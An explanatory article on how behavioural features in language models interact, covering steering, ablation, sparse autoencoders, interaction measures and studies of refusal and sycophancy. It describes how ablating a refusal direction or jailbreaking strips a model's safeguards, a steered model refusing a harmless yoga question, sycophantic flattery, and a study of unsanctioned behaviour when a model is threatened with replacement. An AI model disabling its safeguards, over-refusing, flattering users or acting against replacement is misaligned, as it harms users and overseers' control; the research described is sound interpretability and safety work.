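# How behavioural features interact in language models, and what studying one feature at a time misses

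## What is a behavioural feature, and why are features studied one at a time?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to behave in certain ways, such as answering helpfully, refusing dangerous requests and not flattering the user. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this behaviour from the numbers inside the network. Much of this research studies *features*, which are directions or learned units inside a model whose activity tracks a recognisable concept or tendency. A *behavioural feature* is one whose activity changes how the model acts, for example whether it flatters, lies or refuses.

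Researchers mostly study these features one at a time. They find one, change it, leave everything else alone and record what happens to the output. Most studies leave open whether the result still holds when other features are more or less active.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. For every token the model carries a list of 4,096 numbers, the activation vector. It starts as a fixed list that belongs to the token, and each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on token i as two additions:

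x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and they can write into it too. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

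A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, models represent concepts as such directions. The dot product of the activation and a concept's direction (the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products) measures how strongly the concept is present.

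A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) works from the further hypothesis that models use these extra directions to hold more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. This causes some interference, because pushing along one direction also pushes slightly along its near neighbours. Linearity and superposition are both working assumptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) treats linearity as a useful simplification that holds in many cases and fails in others.

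### Tools for finding and changing a feature

The simplest way to get a direction is a difference of means. A researcher writes one set of prompts that brings out the behaviour and another that does not, runs the model on both, averages the activations within each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

Anything the two sets of prompts share should roughly cancel, but other differences between them, such as topic or length, stay in v along with the behaviour, so the choice of prompts matters. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and each template token between the instruction and the reply, then kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set.

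*Steering* means adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The model's weights don't change. Finding a good α takes some searching. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the target trait grew stronger up to a low or moderate α and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent as α increased.

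*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution. For a direction r of length one, the researcher subtracts however much of it the activation contains:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can add it back. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour can occur without it. The results can differ, for instance if the model has another way to produce the same output.

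A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations without changing them. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes the dot product of the activation with a learned direction and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the direction until the probabilities match a set of labels. A probe that works shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

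With each of these tools somebody has to name the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) drops that requirement. It is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each d is a direction, b is a constant, and each f is the current activity of one feature, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, which keeps the number of active features small. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

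SAEs have found many features that nobody would have thought to look for, but their record as steering tools is weaker. Wu and colleagues compared methods on two Google Gemma models and found that SAEs did worse than the difference of means, and that prompting the model for the concept beat every form of steering. More than a year later, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still reported no clear advantage for SAE steering in comparable settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that their set-ups and aims varied too much for easy conclusions about how well SAEs work.

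A *transcoder* is a wide network with few active units, trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this method. While an SAE describes the activation vector at one point in the model, a transcoder describes what happens between two points, so researchers can compute how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later one. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoder features to build *attribution graphs*, each of which shows, for one prompt, which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output.

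### The standard study

With these tools, a researcher typically finds a feature, labels it by looking at the text that activates it, changes only that feature, and reports how the output changes.

In a famous example, Templeton and colleagues found an SAE feature that was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and also in images. When they clamped the feature (held it at a fixed value) at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on mistakes in computer code. When they clamped it high on correct code, the model printed an error message for an error that did not exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

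The final step, labelling the feature, matters most. Ronge and colleagues use two criteria for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part is active when the concept appears in the input, and changing the part changes the role of the concept in the output. Labels cover only the first criterion. With millions of features, researchers usually have a second language model write the labels from samples of activating text, without testing what each feature does. For behavioural features, there is a large difference between what activates a feature and what it does. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, and warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

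Ronge and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects were fragile, depending on the layer, the steering strength and the surrounding text. We would expect the surrounding text to matter if a feature's effect varied with what else was active, but the replication does not establish this as the cause.

### The refusal direction, and what came after it

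The best-known result of this kind is about refusal. Arditi and colleagues took 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and extracted one difference-of-means direction from each. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

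Later studies use the same kind of intervention but no longer assume that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, instead of averaging over prompts, to search for any direction with the right effects. They found several, along with cones of directions in which every positive mixture also controls refusal. They also showed that intervening on one direction can affect another at right angles to it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from the direction for refusing it. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

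In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks the model has no means to perform. The cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet steering along any of them gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation did reveal a difference. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. Arditi and colleagues had tested ablation on harmful requests, so they could not have seen these remaining refusals. Their intervention does what they reported, but it was a poor guide to how many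 things inside the model produce a refusal.

### Many behaviours, one at a time

Since then, single-feature research has grown mostly by repeating the same kind of study. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran it on 53 traits, including empathy in a clinician, sarcasm and resourcefulness, in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they extracted a difference-of-means direction, steered with it at five strengths and several layers, and had a language model score the trait in the output from 0 to 100. They called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from steering, and *steerable* if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called the rest *intractable*, including traits for which the method produced no usable direction.

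Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, while gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable and 29 natural. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. Steering had the largest effect on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and hallucination. The exact figures may be unreliable because gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the models tested, and because there was no comparison with random directions. Without that comparison, some of the gain may come from disturbing the model in general.

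Raj (2026) did run that comparison in *How Far Can You Steer?*, on seven behaviours in four models. Raj measured the share of probability that a model gave to whichever of two answers matched the behaviour. Across 109 chosen settings, steering moved this share in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on held-out questions. Random directions of the same length barely moved it, as did directions built from the same examples with the labels shuffled.

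Steering is popular in large part because it can show causation. A probe gives a correlation, whereas in a steering experiment with controls, the researcher changes one thing and the behaviour follows. Steering also takes few resources. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* that a few hundred synthetic examples are enough to extract a direction, and that nobody has to retrain the model. They also observe that most studies steer for only a handful of traits and generally apply one vector at a time.

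Features are also studied one at a time because there are far more combinations than single features. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) work with a list of 67 behaviours. Steering each alone means at most 67 interventions, but there are 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs and 67 × 66 × 65 / 6 = 47,905 triples. Their design uses 96 prompts, five strengths and four samples at each strength, which makes 1,920 generated texts per direction and about 128,000 per model. At the same rate, the pairs would take about 4.2 million texts and the triples about 92 million. These totals assume that the strengths in a combination rise and fall together. Crossing five strengths of one direction with five of another would require five times as many texts for the pairs.

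Zeng and colleagues faced the same constraint. A full sweep for one trait in Qwen3-8B took 9.6 hours on a single high-end processor, so 53 traits take about three weeks. Sweeps of that size for all 1,378 pairs would take a year and a half. They tested only the 171 pairs among 19 of the traits, in one model, at one layer and one strength.

There are good practical reasons to change one feature at a time, but applying the results to other settings assumes that the levels of the other features don't matter. Suppose a study reports that adding a direction raises a flattery score by 20 points. The researcher measured that increase with every other feature at whatever level the test prompts produced. The increase could be different in a long conversation, or in a model that is playing a villain or already being steered towards something else, because the other features may be at different levels.

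B(a, c) is the behaviour score when the feature of interest is at level a and the other features start at levels c. A single-feature study estimates B(a′, c₀) − B(a, c₀) for one background c₀. The assumption is that this difference stays the same when c₀ changes. If it does not, the effect of changing two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers call this discrepancy an *interaction*. Adding αv is linear at the layer where the researcher adds it, but the attention and MLP steps in later layers are not, so the architecture does not guarantee that the difference will stay the same.

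## What does it mean for two features to interact?

Detecting an interaction between two features, A and B, takes four measurements. Let Y be a score for some behaviour, such as the percentage of a model's replies that flatter the user. The researcher measures Y with neither feature on, with only A on, with only B on, and with both on. The interaction is

I = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

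If I is zero, the two single-feature effects add up to the joint effect. If it is positive, the joint effect is larger than their sum, and if it is negative, the joint effect is smaller. Regrouping the terms shows why this matters for single-feature studies:

I = [Y(both) − Y(B only)] − [Y(A only) − Y(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of A when B is on, and the second is the effect when B is off. A study that changes only A measures just one of the two.

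"On" and "off" stand for two levels of a feature that the researcher picks, such as ablated and clamped at the usual maximum. Most features have a continuous range, so a different choice of levels can give a different I. I can also depend on the rest of the model's activity. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) defines the interaction of two SAE features relative to a background, the set of other features the researcher leaves in place. If I varies with the background, more than two features are interacting, and separating their effects takes a larger experiment.

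### Conjunction and redundancy

Here are three invented ways in which flattery could depend on A and B:

| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Conjunction | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | +80 |
| Redundancy | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | −80 |

In the conjunction, the model flatters only when both features are on. A researcher who starts from neutral prompts and steers each feature separately will see no change, and may conclude that neither feature affects flattery. A researcher who starts with both features on and ablates A will see flattery fall from 90% to 10%, and may credit A with all 80 points. Ablating B gives the same result, so the researcher would credit B with 80 points as well, for a total of 160 points when the whole effect is only 80.

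Two features are redundant when either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Turning on either A or B raises flattery by 80 points, but when both are on, ablating just one makes no difference. Someone who only ablated features one at a time would conclude that the model flatters for reasons unrelated to A or B.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem for patching, in which a researcher copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. In a conjunction, copying one part from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't has no effect, while copying in the opposite direction does. In a redundant system, the results are reversed. Either experiment alone can therefore miss parts that contribute to the behaviour, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) traces the consequences for algorithms that search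 for circuits. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the redundant case for an idealised model with several redundant carriers of a signal. Patching in any one carrier flips the model's decision, but ablating any one does not.

Redundancy certainly occurs in real models. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads (separate units within an attention step) do most of the work of writing the right name. Their experiment concerns these heads and not features, but the logic is the same. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three together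 with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations. (Measuring damage instead of behaviour flips the sign of the interaction, so redundancy appears as joint damage greater than the sum.)

These backups are harder to find than the invented example suggests, because they do very little until the main heads fail. In that example, turning on B alone would reveal that B can cause flattery. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, with and without the main heads in place, and look for candidates whose effect is larger when the main heads are gone. This ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

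The clearest example of something close to a conjunction comes from prompts. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. Some instructions that were harmless or even helpful alone hurt performance when combined. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini's solve rate was 12.2 percentage points lower than expected from the instructions' separate effects. The two GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect, so an interaction found in one model may not occur in another.

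### How a rectifier produces an interaction

A rectifier is a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Many neural networks use rectifiers or smoother functions with a similar bend. Imagine a unit r that pushes the model towards refusal. It receives input from a feature d, which is active when a request looks dangerous, and a feature k, which is active when the context looks innocent:

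r = max(0, d − k)

Let d be 10 when on, let k be 6 when on, and let both be 0 when off. These values are invented too.

| | Neither | d only | k only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the rectifier, max(0, d − k) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| Without it, d − k | 0 | 10 | −6 | 4 | 0 |

With the rectifier, k lowers r by 6 when d is on and has no effect when d is off, because r is already zero. A researcher who steered k only on harmless requests would conclude that it has no role in refusal, even though it removes more than half of r's activity on dangerous requests.

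The result also depends on the range of values tested. Suppose the researcher compares d = 10 with d = 20, instead of 0 with 10. With k off, r is 10 at the lower level of d and 20 at the higher level. With k on, r is 4 and 14. The interaction is 14 − 20 − 4 + 10 = 0, because r stays above zero, where the rectifier outputs d − k unchanged. Two careful studies of the same pair of features could therefore disagree about whether they interact.

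Thresholds can also produce the patterns in the previous section. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) is a conjunction because it equals 1 only when both are 1. A ceiling, min(1, a + b), produces redundancy.

Ma and colleagues prove the general point behind the second row of the table, which is that features at the changed layer cannot interact if everything between that layer and the behaviour score is a weighted sum plus a constant. Real models don't meet this condition, but they are often fairly close. In 57 combinations of model, layer and task, Ma and colleagues kept or removed different subsets of the most active features and tested how well the features' separate effects predicted the result. The separate effects never explained the result fully, but in many cases the unexplained part was small. Most tasks were things like copying a word or making a verb agree with its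 subject, so the finding may not extend to flattery or deception.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) also gives evidence about how often features meet at the same neuron in a small story-writing model. It uses a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but describes many layers with one set of features. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total input from features, measured by absolute size. In the layer shown, keeping only that feature at every neuron preserved about 10% of the performance achieved with the full set. Most neurons in that model therefore appear to combine several features, which creates many opportunities for interaction. However, the study's interaction measure is closer to an upper limit, because it counts the weaker inputs even when the neuron stays above its threshold and the inputs simply add up.

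### Gating and suppression

In the rectifier example, feature k suppresses r because it lowers r's activity, and feature d gates k because k affects r only when d is on. Suppression can occur without any interaction. If the rectifier is removed, k still lowers r, but by the same 6 units whether d is on or off.

Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour scores alone whether one feature is suppressing another. Suppose that feature A raises the rate of flattery from 10% to 90% when feature B is off, but only to 30% when B is on, and that B has no effect by itself. The interaction is 30 − 90 − 10 + 10 = −60 percentage points. B could be lowering A's activity, or it could be leaving that activity unchanged and blocking its effect in a later layer. Researchers have to measure A's activity with B on and with B off to find out which. A study of A alone would report an effect of either 80 or 20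 points, depending on whether B was on in its test prompts.

The scores also don't determine which feature is the gate. Swapping A and B in the formula leaves I unchanged, so if B alters the effect of A, A alters the effect of B by the same amount. In a conjunction, each feature gates the other. Calling only one of them the gate is a claim about the mechanism, which needs evidence from inside the model.

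### When A acts through B

In a causal chain, feature A turns on feature B, which changes the behaviour, and A affects the output only through B. Such a chain is easy to confuse with an interaction, because it can look like redundancy in one experiment and conjunction in another.

Suppose that A activates B, and B raises flattery from 10% to 90%. Steering A, B or both then gives 90%. The formula gives 90 − 90 − 90 + 10 = −80, the same result as for redundancy. On a prompt where A is on and has activated B, ablating either feature lowers flattery to 10%, because ablating A also turns B off. Both features therefore appear necessary, as in a conjunction.

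We can tell these apart by holding B fixed while changing A. With B clamped off, the score is 10% whether A is on or off. With B clamped on, it is 90% either way. The interaction is 90 − 10 − 90 + 10 = 0. A single-feature study would correctly find that A causes flattery, but would be wrong to treat A's 80-point effect as separate from B's.

In related work on refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected in later layers, and they found several refusal directions that pass this test. Passing is good evidence against a chain, but it doesn't rule out an interaction, because two independent directions can still feed the same rectifier later in the model.

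### The answer depends on the scale

Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are harmful with neither feature on, 30% with either one on, and 62.3% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is positive, with I = 62.3 − 30 − 30 + 10 = 12.3.

When each rate p is converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the rates become −2.20, −0.85, −0.85 and 0.50. Each feature alone adds 1.35, and the two together add 2.70, so there is no interaction. On a third scale, ratios, the same behaviour gives a negative interaction, because each feature alone triples the rate but both together multiply it by about 6.2 instead of 9.

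Whether two factors interact, and in which direction, can depend on the scale used to measure their effects, a problem epidemiologists have dealt with for decades. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) give lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The interaction is about +3 percentage points on the additive scale, but it is negative on the ratio scale, because the joint risk is 41 times the baseline and multiplying the separate ratios predicts about 53 times. They point out that if both factors have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these scales. Reporting that "an interaction exists" therefore conveys very little unless the scale is named.

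Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. In a conjunction, A has no effect when B is off and a large effect when B is on, and no such rescaling can make those two effects equal. The same is true of redundancy, and of reversals, in which A raises the behaviour on one background and lowers it on another. The scale itself forces other interactions. If the baseline is 50% and each feature alone raises the rate to 90%, adding the effects predicts 130%. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction in percentage points must be negative.

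If a developer wants to know how much harm a deployed model will do, percentage points seem to be the best scale, because they convert directly into numbers of replies. In the example above, adding the separate effects predicts 500 harmful replies per 1,000, but the true figure is 623. The extra 123 replies are just as harmful even though the effects add up in log-odds.

Log-odds have advantages for studying causes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compares a rise in unsanctioned behaviour from 1% to 5% with a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are rises of four percentage points, but the first is a far larger relative change, and log-odds reflect this. On the log-odds scale, changes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are roughly equal, because each about doubles the odds. The study uses this scale to estimate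 the effects of 12 aspects of a model's situation, such as whether it is threatened with replacement. Its main regression adds the 12 effects together, so it assumes that they don't interact in log-odds and doesn't test this assumption.

In at least one case, the assumption holds up well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personas such as a psychopath, while also giving it up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. They fitted this equation:

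log-odds of a persona answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. No term multiplies m by N, so the effects of steering and examples add together. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. When the same data are expressed as probabilities, however, there are sudden jumps, where a little more steering or a few more examples make the model adopt the persona. A developer who tested steering and examples separately could find both nearly harmless and still find that the model adopts the persona when they are combined.

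This additivity has limits. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that log-odds change roughly in proportion to steering strength when steering is moderate, but that the relationship becomes nonlinear and can break down when steering is strong. Steering two features moderately at the same time can add up to strong steering, so an interaction in log-odds may only mean that the combined steering was too strong.

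VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both an additive and a multiplicative scale. The simplest approach for steering studies would be to publish all four scores, so that readers can calculate either. Scores from a language model acting as judge are harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 on a 4-point scale is as large as the step from 3 to 4. A small interaction may reflect only how the judge uses the scale.

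### Co-activation, similar directions and cross-effects

Features that are often active together don't necessarily interact. A feature for legal vocabulary and one for formal tone might be active in the same documents, yet their combined effect might be exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two features that are never active together in ordinary text might still interact strongly when a researcher steers both.

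Co-activation can also mislead when steering A has a larger effect on prompts where B is naturally on than on prompts where it is off. The effect of A differs between the two groups of prompts, but B may not be the reason. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour. The cause might be a gene associated with that colour, in which case dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works. To show that B is responsible, the researcher has to change B too.

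Cosine similarity is no better a guide to whether two features interact. In the rectifier example, d and k could be orthogonal and still interact, because r reads from both. If two directions are nearly identical, steering with both is much like steering with one at double strength. The interaction formula then reduces to Y(2α) − 2Y(α) + Y(0), which measures the curvature of the response to a single direction. If that response levels off, the result will look like redundancy between two features when there is only one.

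*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines similarity and co-activation in one measure. The measure is the cosine similarity of two features, multiplied by how often both are active and by the average product of their activities when they are. If two features are never active together, the result is zero, however similar their directions. This is more informative than cosine similarity alone, but it describes how features overlap when an SAE reconstructs an activation, and Costa and Tolooshams caution that it doesn't by itself imply any effect on behaviour.

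A cross-effect is the change in one behaviour when a researcher steers a different one, for example a drop in refusals after steering towards conciseness. Measuring a cross-effect takes two conditions, with the steering off and on, while measuring an interaction takes four, one for each combination of the two features being off or on. Steering towards conciseness could lower refusals by 20 points whether or not a refusal feature is active, which would be a large cross-effect with no interaction. It could also interact with the refusal feature by weakening that feature's effect, even if it had no effect on refusals by itself. Unlike interactions, cross-effects need not be symmetric. Ong and colleagues found pairs of behaviours where steering the first increased the second, but steering the second reduced the first.

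## Is sycophancy one feature, or a combination of traits such as agreeableness?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Many steering studies extract one direction for it and treat it as a single quantity that can be turned up or down. If sycophancy is a combination of several features, the effect of changing one may depend on the others. There is fairly good evidence that sycophancy has more than one part, but much less that the parts are personality traits such as agreeableness.

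### A sum of personality traits

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes that a sycophancy direction is a sum of trait directions. It takes the traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits, each divided into four narrower facets.

| Trait | People who score high | Some of its facets |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | avoid manipulating others, feel no special entitlement | sincerity, modesty |
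| Emotionality | worry, want emotional support | anxiety, dependence, sentimentality |
| Extraversion | are confident, sociable and energetic | liveliness, social self-esteem |
| Agreeableness | forgive, compromise, judge leniently | flexibility, gentleness, patience |
| Conscientiousness | are organised, careful and accurate | prudence, diligence |
| Openness to experience | are curious and imaginative | inquisitiveness, creativity |

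For each trait, they built a dataset of 200 contrasting pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a high level of the trait and the other a low level. The difference of means between the two sets gave the trait's direction. They made a sycophancy direction in the same way. The simplest formula they suggested was

v(sycophancy) ≈ v(agreeableness) − v(conscientiousness)

They also suggested combinations of facets. Flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness should produce warm, deferential agreement. Social self-esteem plus patience minus modesty should produce flattery that improves the flatterer's own standing.

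The only results in this first paper are cosine similarities from four small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to extraversion, not agreeableness, and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also had a notable similarity to honesty-humility, which is odd because in HEXACO, people who score low on this trait flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suspect that the modesty facet is responsible. The similarity to extraversion may come from an enthusiastic style shared by the prompts for extraversion and sycophancy. The researchers planned to vary the language of the prompts more in later work.

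They also left the causal tests for later, so nobody had yet added the trait directions together to see whether this made a model sycophantic. Even a perfect geometric match would not show whether the traits interact, because the sum of two trait directions could work well as a sycophancy direction even if sycophancy required both traits together.

### Three modes of sycophancy

Their follow-up, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), replaces the single formula with three proposed kinds of sycophancy, called modes.

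| Mode | Why the character agrees | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Passive affiliative (warm) | to keep the relationship harmonious | gentleness + flexibility + dependence − prudence |
| Strategic ingratiation (ingratiating) | to win approval | flexibility + liveliness − sincerity |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant (avoidant) | to escape a backlash | flexibility + anxiety − prudence |

All three recipes include flexibility, a facet of agreeableness, so the modes contain some agreeableness by design. The study used the recipes to write character descriptions, which served as system prompts. It never added trait directions together, so the 2025 formula remains untested.

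The experiment used one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, and 948 short situations in which somebody is under pressure to agree. In one, a manager asks for a sign-off on misleading quarterly results. The researchers gave the model each situation under the three sycophantic personas and a neutral one, for a total of 3,792 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the activation at the last token and subtracted the neutral persona's activation for the same situation. Before the subtraction, the activations mostly reflected the situation, and those of two personas facing the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

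All three personas (warm, ingratiating and avoidant) made the replies far more sycophantic. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated them between 0.87 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the neutral persona. But the judge had trouble telling the three modes apart. When it had to identify which persona had produced a reply, choosing from these three, the neutral one and an anti-sycophantic one, it was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It identified the ingratiating mode in 72% of cases but the avoidant mode in only 18.7%, usually mistaking avoidant replies for warm ones. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 57.5% of the time. Probes of the model's internal activations, however, separated the modes perfectly on held-out situations at every layer tested from layer 14 on.

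This gap between text and activations is less striking than it looks. The probes were trained on about 3,000 labelled activations, while the judge worked from a written rubric. A text classifier trained on as many labelled examples might do much better. The persona description is also still in the prompt when the model produces the activation, so a probe could score 100% by detecting which description is there.

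To deal with this second problem, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 new scenarios with no persona, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. A new probe separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22, so the persona text can't be the whole explanation. However, each mode had a different trigger: a vulnerable person who wants reassurance, a chance of recognition or promotion, or a hostile person who might retaliate. They acknowledge that the probe may have separated the modes by picking up on such regularities in the situation text.

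In a harder test, the researchers applied the probe trained on personas to the persona-free scenarios. At layer 18, it did no better than chance, which is 33%. After they standardised each dataset separately, to remove the constant shift that a persona prompt causes, it reached 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. So something carries over between the two settings. It might be a mode of sycophancy, or it might be a shared theme, because the avoidant persona's description mentions backlash and the avoidant scenarios contain people who threaten it.

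### Why adding the directions worked and removing them did little

The follow-up also tested whether the modes' directions affect behaviour. For each mode, the researchers subtracted the neutral activation from the mode's activations and found the directions along which the results varied most. They then ran the model with the neutral persona and added the mode's average shift along the top eight directions at layer 18. This recovered 0.98 of the full behavioural shift for the ingratiating mode, 0.86 for the warm mode and 0.40 for the avoidant mode.

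Only the first of these numbers is reliable. Its standard deviation across situations was 0.34, while those of the other two were about 2.3, several times their averages. The avoidant result also varied widely with the number of directions, from 1.53 with four to 0.12 with sixteen.

For the removal test, the model ran with a sycophantic persona, and the researchers deleted the mode's top 32 directions from the last token at layer 22. They measured how much the prediction of the next token changed:

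necessity = (change from deleting the mode's directions − change from deleting random ones) / (change from zeroing the whole layer − change from deleting random ones)

The scores were 0.063 for the warm mode, 0.008 for the ingratiating mode and 0.012 for the avoidant mode. With another method of choosing directions, the ingratiating score rose only to 0.068.

Jain and colleagues attribute their result to redundancy, a natural explanation when adding a set of directions produces a behaviour but removing them barely affects it. A second route to the behaviour might come from the prompt, which still contains the persona description. Later layers can read that description again through attention and restore what the researchers deleted. The broader ablation that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal avoids this problem.

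Another result from the study suggests that the backup is not in the same activation. After deleting the top ten directions at layer 18, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left. It identified the mode correctly in 34% of examples on average, about the same as guessing among the three modes. Any second copy of the mode is therefore more likely to be at other tokens or in other layers, or to take a form that a linear probe can't detect.

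The 7% figure compares the damage from deleting the directions with the damage from zeroing an entire layer, which also disrupts much that is unrelated to sycophancy. A deletion could therefore weaken a mode considerably and still get a low score. The removal test did not score any replies for sycophancy, so the figure doesn't show that sycophancy fell by less than 7%. The scores of 0.98 and 0.008 are not directly comparable either, because the two tests used different layers, numbers of directions and measures. A better test of redundancy would score the replies after deleting the directions alone, the suspected backups alone, and both.

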